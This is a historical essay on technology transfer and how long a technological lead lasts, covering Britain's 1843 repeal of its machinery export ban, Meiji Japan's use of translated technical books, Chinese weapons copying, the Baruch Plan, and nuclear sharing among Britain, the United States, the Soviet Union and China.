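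Gladstone, by then president of the Board of Trade, answered this argument in August 1843, in the speech that opens the machinery debate in Hansard's *House Of Commons*. Foreigners already had mills, he said, so the only question was how much more they should pay for equipment. Without the ban they would still pay 10 per cent for carriage and 10 to 15 per cent in import duty on a British machine, so they would save 5 to 10 per cent on the machine. Opponents of export had themselves put machinery at no more than 5 per cent of the value of the goods it produced, so the saving on the goods would be between a quarter and a half of one per cent.

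Gladstone's estimate applies only to machines of equal quality. Tennent had reported that some continental mills paid premiums of 50 to 75 per cent for smuggled British machinery, which suggests that British machines were better than local ones by much more than Gladstone's figure allows. Gladstone's argument that the ban could not be enforced was stronger. Britain had no system for inspecting exports, and he thought the country would never pay for one. Hindley proposed moving enforcement from the port to the workshop by making each machine maker submit a regular list of what he had built, but the government did not try this.

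When the House of Lords debated the change on 21 August, Earl Stanhope asked, according to Hansard, how ministers could claim both that machines were already leaving freely and that repeal would greatly increase the trade. Both could be true if British machines replaced Belgian ones, and there was some evidence of this. Makers in Zurich had reportedly given up cotton machinery once Britain relaxed its controls, and Belgian makers had complained to their government's minister in London that British competition was displacing them.

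The Commons approved the bill in principle by 96 votes to 18, and Parliament passed it within two weeks as part of a customs bill. It was late in the session, and Stanhope remarked that too few peers were present to form a jury.

### Whether a large lead made repeal easy

The manufacturers' opposition prevented repeal in 1825, when Britain's lead in making machinery was larger than in 1843 and, according to Gladstone, other countries made scarcely any. By 1843 Belgium was exporting machinery worth £146,000 in an average year, and cotton and woollen manufacturers no longer objected as a body. The flax spinners opposed repeal longest. Tennent put the cost of a new flax mill at about £8 a spindle in Ghent and £5 or less in Belfast, a much greater disadvantage for foreign spinners than the 20 to 30 per cent Gladstone gave. The British manufacturers with the largest advantage were the least willing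 to give it up, although the flax trade was also suffering from new French duties on linen yarn.

The expected trend in Britain's lead mattered more than its size. Ministers thought that Britain was losing its lead in machine making and could recover it only by selling machines abroad. They were much more confident about advantages that the ban did not protect, such as cheap coal and iron. They argued that machines would always cost less in the country that built them and that British mills would get each improvement first. Britain therefore had little to lose by sharing, but it could not expect much in return either. In 1839 and 1840, when France was considering its duty on linen yarn, British linen spinners were willing to accept free export of machinery if that would prevent the duty. The two countries made no such bargain, and Britain repealed the ban in 1843 without any concession from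 France. The prime minister, Robert Peel, quoted a Belfast spinner named Herdman on how much the duties had hurt France. Another member of Parliament then read the rest of Herdman's sentence, which warned against handing over "the weapons by which we have obtained the commercial victory" for nothing.

### Why the machines were not enough

Access to the machines was clearly not the only obstacle for poorer countries. After 1843 anyone with the money could buy British spinning machinery, but in 1911 Britain and the United States still had 61 per cent of the world's factory cotton spindles, and the poorer countries outside the industrial core had only 22 per cent between them (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, 2025, *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*).

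Part of the explanation is absorptive capacity, a term introduced in Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal's *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) for a firm's ability to recognize the value of outside knowledge and use it. They argued that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows about related subjects, so learning makes further learning easier. Firms build it partly through their own research, and one that stops investing in a fast-moving field may fail to notice new developments there. The same reasoning applies to countries. One trained man, Slater, was enough to start a mill in Rhode Island because it had merchants with capital and metalworkers who could make parts to his instructions. He could have done much less without them.

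How quickly a laggard can catch up also depends on the form that knowledge takes. Written knowledge is easy to copy and can reach people who never meet its author, while people usually need a teacher to learn tacit know-how. A laggard can catch up quickly if most of what it needs is in books that its people can read. If the essential part is tacit, it has to hire teachers, send students abroad or repeat the leader's mistakes.

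The best test of the value of written knowledge is Japan after the Meiji Restoration of 1868, when a new government set out to adopt Western technology. Juhász and colleagues searched library catalogues in 33 languages and found that in 1870, 84 per cent of technical books were in English, French, German or Italian. Japanese had no words for many of the things the books described. Government translators produced English-Japanese dictionaries in 1862 and 1871, and coined terms from Chinese characters, such as "electric message" for telegraph. Between 1880 and 1890 the number of technical books in Japan's national library rose from 706 to 2,823. Manufactured goods made up about a quarter of Japanese exports until 1883 and about 60 per cent by the late 1890s.

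Many other things changed in Japan in those years, so Juhász and colleagues compared industries. They collected 460 English-language technical manuals and measured how closely the vocabulary for each industry matched that of British patents from 1780 to 1852. Textile yarn scored highest, while spices and lead ranked near the bottom. Industries with high scores had more to gain from reading about British technology. The score did not depend on which books the Japanese chose to translate, so it could not simply reflect a government preference for promising industries.

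Among 71 Japanese industries, exports grew 12 percentage points a year faster between the early 1880s and the late 1900s in those with a score one standard deviation higher. Productivity, which the study inferred from trade flows, grew 1.2 points a year faster. Over thirty years, that would leave an industry about 43 per cent more productive than otherwise. Before 1880, however, industries with higher scores had grown more slowly. The relationship turned positive around 1890, soon after the surge in technical books and more than thirty years after Japan opened to foreign trade.

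Neither the opening to trade nor the reforms of the 1870s easily explains this timing. The comparison with other countries gives weaker support. By the study's estimates, a higher score went with export growth that was less than one point a year faster in regions that spoke one of the four main technical languages, and about seven points a year slower in other regions outside Japan. Juhász and colleagues suggest that Japan had more to learn because it started later.

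Japan relied on teachers and schools as well as books. The government hired 2,400 foreign instructors and advisers for about 9,500 person-years of work, and by 1890 more than 90 per cent of boys were enrolled in elementary school. Large cotton mills trained their workers with translated catalogues and instructions from Platt Brothers, a Lancashire machine maker, so British exporters were by then teaching their customers how to compete with Lancashire. China published large numbers of technical books after 1949 but did not see sustained growth until after 1976. Juhász and colleagues conclude that written knowledge in the local language was necessary but not sufficient, though "necessary" seems too strong for a result that depends so heavily on one country.

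### Weapons that are harder to copy

The Japanese were learning technologies that were already decades old, which engineers had had time to write down. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2018) argue that military technology has become so much more complex that copying the newest weapons now saves little time or money. Many scholars had assumed that a rising state could copy the leader's weapons cheaply and skip the cost of inventing them. A modern weapon contains many subsystems that have to work together almost perfectly, and much of the knowledge of how to achieve this is tacit. In War on the Rocks, Gilli and Gilli quoted the line "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen" from the former defense secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors.

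Gilli and Gilli compare two attempts to copy a leader. Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, and Germany had comparable ships in service by 1909. China's first stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017, twelve years after the American F-22, and the early aircraft flew with Russian engines. The engines of an older Chinese fighter, the J-15, also had problems. Jet engines illustrate the difficulty of copying, since a failure rate of even 0.1 per cent is too high for an aircraft with only one engine (Gilli and Gilli, *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology*, The Diplomat, 2019).

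Two cases cannot establish a trend over a century, particularly when one is a battleship and the other is among the hardest machines to build. A state that is behind may also gain a great deal from an imperfect copy. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology* attributes improvements in Chinese weapons mainly to better manufacturing combined with foreign technology, some of it obtained by espionage. An article in China-US Focus argues that imitation lets China produce new equipment faster and in larger numbers than the United States, but adds that a less advanced state can fail to use the chance to imitate.

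Later events also suggest that China could catch up, though slowly. By 2021 it was flying J-20s with Chinese engines, and in December 2024 two new tailless Chinese combat aircraft appeared in flight. A country that has trained enough engineers can continue without foreign help, as China did with its nuclear programme after Soviet aid ended. Gilli and Gilli's argument therefore gives a leader in complex weapons reason to expect a rival to take longer to catch up than its stolen designs alone would suggest. The argument is much less reassuring when the rival is training engineers and building its own factories, because each aircraft it builds, even a bad one, adds to its absorptive capacity.

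## The American atomic monopoly and the offer of international control, 1945 to 1949

In the summer of 1945 only the United States had an atomic bomb, and its officials had to guess how long a rival would need to build one. Their guesses ranged from about four years to never. By June 1946 the government had formally offered to hand the technology to an international authority and give up its bombs, on conditions that the Soviet Union would not accept.

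Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, began the argument inside the cabinet. In July 1945 he had advised President Truman to go slowly on sharing until Russia became a freer country, and to see whether the American head start could help bring that about. By September he had changed his mind, writing in his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945) that Moscow would resent any demand for internal change. He warned that if the United States kept negotiating with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip", the Soviets would grow more suspicious and work harder on their own bomb.

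He proposed that the United States talk with the British and then make a direct offer to Moscow. The United States would stop making and improving bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same. It would impound its existing bombs if all three promised not to use one without the others' consent, and it might share the commercial uses of atomic energy. He thought the Soviets would not take seriously a proposal from a conference with many small nations.

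Stimson admitted that his proposal was a gamble on Soviet good faith and might bring a Soviet bomb a little sooner, but he thought a secret arms race was the greater risk. In terms of the break-even rule, he expected the lead to disappear anyway, so sharing would lose little, and he thought that trying to keep it raised the chance of a shared disaster. However, his memorandum provided for no inspectors or penalties, so the United States would have had to take the Soviet Union's word that it had stopped work.

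Truman put the question to his cabinet on 21 September. According to the Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945), Stimson said that the country had no secret to give away, because "the secret will give itself away". Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, saw no alternative to an approach, and several others agreed. Fred Vinson, the treasury secretary, feared that the United States would give everything and receive nothing. He recalled the country's "sleep" from the scrapping of its warships after the First World War until Pearl Harbor. Chadefaux counts the naval limits behind that scrapping as a successful bargain over power. The attorney general, Tom Clark, wanted to keep carrying a big stick, and three members wanted to delay a decision.

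Truman told the cabinet that he was thinking only of exchanging scientific knowledge and would not give away industrial knowledge. That was much less than Vinson had in mind, since the basic science was already public and the hard part was making the material. In August the government had published the Smyth report, a semi-technical history of the project. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021). The press nonetheless described the cabinet as debating whether to reveal the secret of the bomb to Russia. In polls that month about 70 per cent of Americans opposed sharing the secret, while 90 per cent thought that the country could not keep it for long.

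### How long the monopoly would last

In his memorandum, Stimson estimated that the Soviet Union would need between four and twenty years to build an atomic bomb without American help. The range came from the scientists, industrialists and officers who had built the American bomb. Robert Patterson, who succeeded Stimson that month, reasoned in his *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* that even a twenty-year lead would end, so the government should use it to prevent an arms race.

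The shorter forecasts led more directly to the same policy. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran wartime science policy, wrote in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. They wanted to share scientific information, set up international inspection, and keep only the manufacturing and military details secret. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, a meeting with industrialists in June 1945 convinced the committee advising Stimson that the lead in production facilities was three to ten years.

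General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, told Stimson in April 1945 that the country would be much safer if it continued to lead. His forecasts of how long the lead would last grew longer as the debate went on. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* counts three different ranges from him within three months of 1945, one of them ten years. From November he usually said twenty. A country that expects to lead for twenty years can settle other disputes first, and this was the policy of James Byrnes, the secretary of state. In the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945), Byrnes says he feels closest to Groves's views and wants to see whether "a decent peace" is possible before discussing the bomb with anyone.

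Groves was confident for two main reasons. He thought Soviet industry too crude, and later called the comparison with America "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation". He was also secretly buying up the world's high-grade uranium, and in December 1945 he claimed control of 97 per cent of output. The secrecy meant that outsiders could not check his reasoning. Inside the project, he used security rules to silence Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard, who correctly thought that the Soviets could find enough ore. Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010), which draws on Michael Gordin's history *Red Cloud at Dawn*, notes that the Soviet Union had large reserves of its own and made good use of German uranium.

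The intelligence agencies were less optimistic than Groves but still wrong. From July 1948 the CIA gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1950 as the earliest. It repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, and five days later the Soviet Union tested a bomb. Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* reports that analysts gave mid-1953 again three days before Truman announced the test.

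The Soviet test came just over four years after the American test of July 1945, which matches the shortest of the scientists' estimates. Those estimates assumed the Soviets would have no help, but they had a good deal. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, passed them information, and Stalin had decided to copy the American process. Without the spies, the monopoly would probably have lasted longer, but it is unlikely to have lasted twenty years.

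Some who expected a short monopoly rejected Stimson's policy and wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. Several air force generals favoured a preventive attack, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening one. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that overconfidence about the American lead, war-weariness and a small stockpile all helped to keep the United States from attacking. Groves's mistake may therefore have made war less likely as well as a deal less attractive.

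### From Acheson and Lilienthal to Baruch

In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada declared their support for international control. By then Byrnes had found that the bomb was not helping him in talks with the Soviets, and in December he took a plan based on Bush's ideas to Moscow. Stalin agreed to set up a United Nations commission on atomic energy. To prepare the American position, Byrnes appointed a committee under Acheson. It relied on consultants led by David Lilienthal, former head of a federal power company, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer.

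The consultants' *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, started from the premise that inspection alone would not work. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium and carry out every activity that could lead to a bomb. Countries could still run research reactors and power plants under licence. Because only the Authority could lawfully separate bomb material, an inspector who found anyone else doing it would not have to work out their intentions.

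The Authority would also spread its plants among countries in a "strategic balance", so that if the system broke down and governments seized the plants on their soil, no state would start the new race far ahead. This made the agreement less dependent on trust. As another safeguard, the consultants hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by adding another form of the same element, so that it would be hard to make a bomb from the fuel. Other scientists, and Groves, immediately doubted that this would work, and they turned out to be right.

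The Acheson-Lilienthal report also recognised that any knowledge the United States gave away could speed up a rival's bomb, so disclosure would go in steps. In its comments on the report, Acheson's committee named at least four, the first being only what other governments needed to judge whether the proposals would work. Meanwhile the United States would keep its plants running, and the report set no date for it to stop making bombs.

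Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a seventy-five-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan at the United Nations. Baruch declined to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas. The Energy Department's history, OSTI's *international control*, says that he adopted most of the report but made one major change, on enforcement. The consultants had left out penalties to avoid implying mistrust of the Soviet Union. In his speech of 14 June 1946, printed as Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" and said that no state should be able to use its Security Council veto to protect itself.

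He had a practical reason for wanting speed, which was that the plan for sharing would itself shorten the warning time. A country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb. Once the Authority had plants in several countries, a government that seized one might need only twelve months, or less if it had prepared in secret.

Baruch also left more of the mining and refining to private firms under the Authority's supervision, and wanted an early survey of the world's uranium and thorium. He spelled out the order of events, which the consultants had mostly implied. Once a system of control was working effectively, with punishments in place, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and give the Authority its full know-how.

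Much of the argument that followed was about the veto, though several Americans thought it was beside the point. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, noted that if a great power broke the treaty, the real penalty would be war, and a veto could not stop the other signatories from fighting. Baruch had pressed the issue so hard at home that he had little room to compromise. To Moscow, losing the veto meant that a majority made up largely of America's friends could find the Soviet Union guilty.

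Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later by proposing the opposite order, in which states would first sign a ban on atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months of its taking effect. Each state would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Two committees would arrange the exchange of information and the supervision of the ban.

### Who would go first

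Each plan left its opponent exposed if the deal broke down halfway.

| Where the deal breaks down | What the United States would hold | What the Soviet Union would hold |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch's order, after the survey of raw materials | Its bombs and factories, and knowledge of Soviet deposits | No bomb, and less secrecy than before |
| Baruch's order, after the Authority takes over dangerous plants | Its finished bombs | No bomb, but any Authority plant on its territory |
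| Gromyko's order, after the bombs are destroyed | No bombs, but the know-how to make more | A bomb programme nobody has inspected, and a much larger army in Europe |

Zaidi and Dafoe call the order of stages in Baruch's plan a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could walk away after the first stage having given up almost nothing. Wallace made a similar objection to Truman in July 1946. He said that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its progress and of its ores, and that the United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue negotiating. In the part of the letter published as *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence* (1946), he asked for a treaty with a definite sequence of events, which Baruch's speech had left to later negotiation. Truman asked Wallace to resign that autumn.

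An example with invented numbers illustrates how much trust the first step required. Suppose the Soviet Union expects a 0.50 share of the future if control succeeds, 0.25 if it opens its sites and the United States then backs out, and 0.45 if it refuses and builds its own bomb. At an 80 per cent chance of American good faith, opening up is worth 0.50 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.45, the same as refusing. At any lower chance, refusing is better. If Stalin is confident enough in his own programme to expect 0.50 from refusing, opening up is never better, even if he trusts the Americans completely.

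The American choice depended on how long the monopoly was forecast to last. Suppose control would be worth 0.50 to the United States and would remove the danger of atomic war, which is worth 0. If a twenty-year monopoly makes keeping the bombs worth 0.70 without a war, the United States should keep them unless doing so carries more than about a 29 per cent chance of war. If a four-year monopoly makes keeping them worth only 0.55, a chance above about 9 per cent is enough to favour control. Groves's forecast and Stalin's confidence could not both be right, but each was a reason to refuse the other side's terms.

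It is difficult to find an order of steps that would have suited both sides, because the most important items did not divide well enough to trade in stages. Once inspectors had found a Soviet plant, American bombers could find it too. The American arsenal was also less divisible than it looked, because it was tiny. The United States had around seven bombs at the end of 1946, while a war plan from that January had called for 196. At one point even Truman did not know the number. The Soviets would have learned from an honest count how little they had to fear for the moment, and the American army was too small to defend western Europe without the bomb.

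The United States could still have made the first concession. Bush and Groves suggested one in November 1945, in their *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*. The country would go on making explosive material but announce that it was storing it as bars instead of assembling bombs, and would later invite international inspectors to check. The United States would have given up only the ability to use the material without warning, and it could have reversed the step if talks failed. Even Groves, who opposed most concessions, signed the proposal. Baruch offered no such step, and American bomb production and testing continued through the negotiations. But the Soviets could not have verified the bars until inspection began, and inspection was what they least wanted.

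Monitoring was a harder problem than the order of steps. Any monitoring good enough to reassure Washington would also have shown it where to strike the Soviet Union, and Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any scheme could have given the United States enough information without looking to Moscow like a threat to Soviet survival. A neutral body that kept its findings to itself might have helped, but the Soviets did not think the United Nations was neutral. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any control organisation to be American in practice.

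### The vote and the competing explanations

The Soviet position shifted slightly in the autumn. Documents from Stalin's files, which David Holloway discusses in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show that Skobel'tsyn warned in October that his side looked as if it opposed verification altogether. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, then attacked the Baruch Plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly, but in November he asked Stalin to let him propose permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin agreed. The Soviet Union gave up little by this concession, since it would have kept its veto there.

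At the end of December 1946 the commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further. Talks continued, and in 1948 the Soviet government was still telling its delegates that production quotas were useless without a ban on the weapons.

Many historians put the failure down to Stalin's determination to have a bomb. He ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, so Baruch's terms cannot have caused it. Gromyko said forty years later he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. This is a late recollection by an interested witness, but it fits the timing of Stalin's order.

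Others blame American bad faith. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946 the administration had given up whatever hope it had of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. Baruch's team preferred no deal to further concessions because they shared Groves's forecast that the United States would stay far ahead for decades. While they negotiated, Congress passed the McMahon Act, which restricted sharing atomic information even with allies. The charge is less fair to Oppenheimer and his colleagues, who seem to have believed that their plan could work. The early uranium survey also had an honest purpose, because controlling the world's uranium required knowing where it was.

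Stalin's secrecy is a separate explanation, since it would have blocked inspection even if he had been willing to do without the bomb. In October 1945 Byrnes observed that American representatives could barely move around Romania and Bulgaria, and that conditions in the Soviet Union would be worse. According to the minutes from the Office of the Historian, he got Oppenheimer to admit that the prospects for inspection there were pretty bad. Foreign inspectors might have found targets for an attack, and might also have weakened the regime's hold on its own people.

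Zaidi and Dafoe think any of several causes would have been enough to prevent an agreement, and that only unlikely events, such as Stalin's death in the autumn of 1945, could have produced one. On the evidence so far this seems right, and the Soviet programme and Soviet secrecy probably mattered more than Baruch's drafting. But the cables from Stalin's files that Holloway discusses date mostly from the last three months of 1946, when both governments had hardened their positions. They give little evidence of how Stalin would have answered a private offer in September 1945, and Truman never made the direct approach Stimson wanted.

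The United States held on to its atomic lead and built a growing stockpile, with more than 100 bombs by 1949, but its lead in years shrank. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. The United States then pushed ahead with the hydrogen bomb and tested it in November 1952, and the Soviet Union followed three years later, in November 1955.

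## Allies that shared nuclear secrets and then stopped, 1940 to 1960

In 1946 the United States withheld its atomic know-how from Britain as well as from the Soviet Union, although British scientists had helped to build the bomb. In 1959 the Soviet Union broke a promise to give China a sample bomb. In both cases the ally waiting for help had already given most of what it had to offer. This may explain why the promises to share were not kept, even though allies have less reason than rivals to fear each other's gains and so should find such promises easier to keep.

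### Britain gives away its lead

In September 1940, during the Battle of Britain, the scientist Henry Tizard led a mission that took British military secrets to Washington. The most valuable was the cavity magnetron, which could power radar sets small enough to fit in an aircraft. Tizard had helped persuade Winston Churchill to hand it over without conditions. Britain hoped for American support and needed American factories because its own were fully occupied with the war. The secret would also be worth little if Britain were defeated before it could make full use of it.

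The United States could use Britain's gift at once. In October the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened a laboratory for the new kind of radar, and its staff grew from thirty to nearly 4,000. Britain had no contract for a share of the results, but it did not need one while both countries wanted Germany to lose.

Tizard's mission also described Britain's atomic research. According to *The British Mission*, an account by the British defence official Fakley, the Americans were working along the same lines with less urgency. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two émigré physicists in Birmingham, had worked out in March 1940 that a fairly small amount of uranium-235 would make a bomb. In July 1941 a British committee reported that a bomb was feasible, and Britain gave the Americans copies of its reports. An American committee reached similar conclusions in November, and President Roosevelt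 ordered an all-out programme.

Roosevelt proposed a joint project that autumn, when Britain had the most to bargain with, but the British showed little interest. According to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, they felt they were ahead in the science and did not realise they could not afford the factories. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, had also argued that whoever owned a plant for enriching uranium could dictate terms to everyone else. Cherwell did not want to be at a neighbour's mercy, however much he trusted him.

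Cherwell was right about the danger, but Britain did not have the steel or the skilled workers to build even a pilot plant. By 1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, was calling its early research "a dwindling asset". In August he offered the Americans a fuller partnership, but the US Army was taking over their project and they probably no longer thought Britain had much to contribute. The Americans soon restricted the exchange to little more than one method of enriching uranium and the use of heavy water in reactors. Churchill and Roosevelt had agreed in June to share everything, but nobody wrote the agreement down. The International Churchill Society (2013) points out that this allowed American officials not to know about it, or to pretend they didn't.

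### The promises of Quebec and Hyde Park

Churchill protested for months before he got a written agreement. In August 1943 he and Roosevelt signed the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), reproduced by Atomic Archive, in which they promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or tell others about it without each other's consent. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum by Arneson, quotes the terms on information, which let scientists working on the same part of the project exchange everything but required case-by-case approval for exchanges about large plants. The president would also decide what commercial benefits Britain received after the war.

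Britain then gave up its own wartime project and sent its scientists to the United States. Nineteen went to Los Alamos, where the Americans were designing the bomb, and about 35 to Berkeley. One of them, James Tuck, suggested the shaped explosive charges that squeeze a bomb's core evenly. Several others led research groups, though the Americans kept them out of the work on plutonium chemistry and metallurgy. General Groves later said the United States could have managed without them. The British gained know-how that no later law could take away. The Soviet Union also gained, because Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British team at Los Alamos, was a Soviet spy.

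In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park that full nuclear collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement" (text in Atomic Archive, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, 1944). According to Brown, Roosevelt never told anyone in his government about the agreement, and he died the following April.

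In November 1945, President Truman and Prime Ministers Clement Attlee of Britain and Mackenzie King of Canada signed a new statement calling for "full and effective cooperation". The British took this to include help with the plutonium reactors they were planning. American officials did not want to help build reactors in a country so exposed to attack. They also said that a new agreement would have to be registered with the United Nations, which might upset the talks on international control.

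Attlee cabled Truman that Britain had given up its wartime work voluntarily and was now entitled to help. He complained that the Americans cooperated on uranium supplies, which benefited them, but much less on know-how, which would benefit Britain. Truman replied that their agreement to cooperate covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him it included designs for plants.

In August 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which barred sharing restricted atomic data with other countries and under which passing on such data could carry the death penalty. Senator McMahon's original bill had allowed some exchange. While Congress was debating it, the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada whose members included the British physicist Alan Nunn May, and the news strengthened opponents of any exchange. Congress did not learn the terms of the Quebec Agreement until after it had passed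 the act.

### What Britain could withhold

Britain had no court to appeal to, but the Americans wanted its uranium and its consent to use the bomb. The Quebec Agreement required that consent, and an arrangement of July 1946 gave Britain half of the new uranium ore. British stocks grew far beyond what the country needed at the time, while the American programme ran short.

In January 1948, under an agreement known as the *modus vivendi*, Britain let the Quebec Agreement lapse and gave the Americans most of the ore. In return, the Americans agreed to exchange information in nine areas, as far as American law allowed. Arneson admitted that in practice they shared less than Britain wanted, and once they had the ore, Britain could do little about it. Britain might have done better to release its ore in stages, as the Americans delivered information, but it depended on American economic help and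 could hardly have held out for long. The exposure of Fuchs in 1950 ended any remaining prospect of a joint programme.

By then Britain was building its own bomb. It tested one in October 1952 and, after several attempts, a true hydrogen bomb in November 1957. A month earlier the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first satellite, which made Americans feel vulnerable. The new prime minister, Harold Macmillan, used the moment to propose that the two countries pool their efforts, and President Eisenhower agreed to seek closer collaboration. Congress amended the law in 1958, and the two governments signed an agreement that is still in force.

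The U.S. Code allows the president to share weapon data to improve an ally's weapons only if the ally "has made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". An ally must do most of the work alone before it qualifies for help. British and American scientists compared their designs in 1958 and found them "remarkably similar", in Fakley's words. The United States gave away much less of its lead than it would have in 1946, and it gained a partner that could offer something in return.

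### Soviet help for China

Stalin had been willing to protect China with Soviet nuclear weapons but not to help it make its own. His successor, Nikita Khrushchev, at first took the same position. When Mao Zedong asked him for nuclear help in October 1954, Khrushchev replied that China was already protected and should spend its money on growth, but he offered a small research reactor. In *Between Aid and Restriction*, a study based on Chinese and Russian archives, Shen and Xia (2012) think he offered even the reactor because he needed Mao's support in the struggle to succeed Stalin. The aid was meant for peaceful use, but in January 1955 Mao and his colleagues secretly approved a weapons programme that would build on it.

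Khrushchev's position was in danger again in June 1957, when senior colleagues tried to remove him. He defeated them and sent an envoy to Beijing to ask for Mao's support, which Mao gave. Less than three weeks after Khrushchev sent the envoy, the chief Soviet adviser told the Chinese that Moscow would help with new weapons. In an agreement of 15 October 1957, the Soviet Union promised equipment for enriching uranium, sample missiles, and a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints. Shen and Xia regard the agreement as Mao's reward for his support.

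Khrushchev's need for Mao's support cannot be the whole explanation for Soviet nuclear aid to China. Ichikawa (2019), in *Reconsidering "Eternal Brotherhood"*, found that the physicist Igor Kurchatov and the minister in charge of the nuclear industry had urged the government in April 1954, six months before Khrushchev's visit, to supply China with a reactor. They wanted to match American nuclear aid to western Europe, and a later letter mentioned the uranium in China, Poland and Czechoslovakia. But the letters proposed research equipment, so they do little to explain why Khrushchev agreed to share the bomb three years later.

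Moscow was selective about the weapons technology it sent to China. The Soviet experts could explain only the 1951 bomb design, and each was supposed to lecture only on the part he had worked on. The R-2 missiles that arrived in December 1957 were no longer in Soviet service. Nie Rongzhen, the marshal in charge of China's advanced weapons, concluded that the Soviets wanted to stay well ahead. Khrushchev later claimed to have kept no secrets from the Chinese, which Shen and Xia call an exaggeration.

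In the summer of 1958 China shelled Jinmen, an island held by the rival Chinese government on Taiwan, without consulting Moscow. The Soviet Union felt obliged to declare publicly that its nuclear weapons protected China, and Khrushchev feared that Mao would drag him into a war with the United States. The two governments also quarrelled over an American Sidewinder missile that had landed in China without exploding. The Chinese delayed handing it over for months, and it arrived without a crucial part of its guidance system. By then Khrushchev was secure at home and no longer needed Mao's help as much.

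The Soviet Union kept a sample bomb meant for China in sealed railway cars while Soviet officials found fault with the storeroom the Chinese had built for it. On 20 June 1959 the Soviet party leadership told the Chinese that it was delaying the transfer, in a letter the Wilson Center has published as *Letter from the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee* (1959). The leadership was negotiating a ban on nuclear tests with the United States and Britain, and argued that the West might abandon the talks if it learned of the transfer. It added that China would need at least two years to produce the material for a bomb and would not need the design before then, so the two parties could decide later.

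According to Shen and Xia, Khrushchev meant this as a warning, and other military aid continued for a time. But relations kept worsening, and by 23 August 1960 every Soviet specialist in the Chinese nuclear industry had left, taking important blueprints with them.

China could not enforce the agreement, because Mao had given his political support in exchange two years before the bomb was due and could only withhold further support. When Moscow asked for China's views on the spread of nuclear weapons in 1959, the Chinese replied that they expected the equipment for the "final products" they had been promised. This gave Khrushchev no reason to trust them more. The Soviet Union also lost its influence over China through the break. Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy, thought the decision was a blunder because it came too late to stop the Chinese bomb and left Moscow without leverage.

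### What China had to do alone

The Soviet Union had promised to help build thirty nuclear industrial projects. By September 1960 only nine were complete, and another nine had to shut down for lack of Soviet equipment and materials. The table shows how far the main parts of the programme had progressed, according to Ichikawa, Shen and Xia, and the official Chinese history that both works use.

| Part of the programme | When Soviet aid ended | Left for China to do |
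|---|---|---|
| Research reactor and cyclotron | Working since 1958 | Nothing |
| Uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou | Largely complete | Finish the installation and start production |
| Reactor for making plutonium | Foundations only | Almost everything |
| Plant for extracting the plutonium | Not yet approved | Everything |
| The bomb | Lectures on the 1951 design, but no sample or blueprints | Design, build and test it |

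Ichikawa thinks the state of these plants partly explains why China made its first bomb from uranium. In July 1959 Premier Zhou Enlai planned to spend eight years on the bomb. Chinese scientists began designing it in early 1960 and submitted a preliminary design in March 1963. China tested it on 16 October 1964, five years after Zhou set the target. The scientists named it "596" after June 1959, the date of the Soviet letter.

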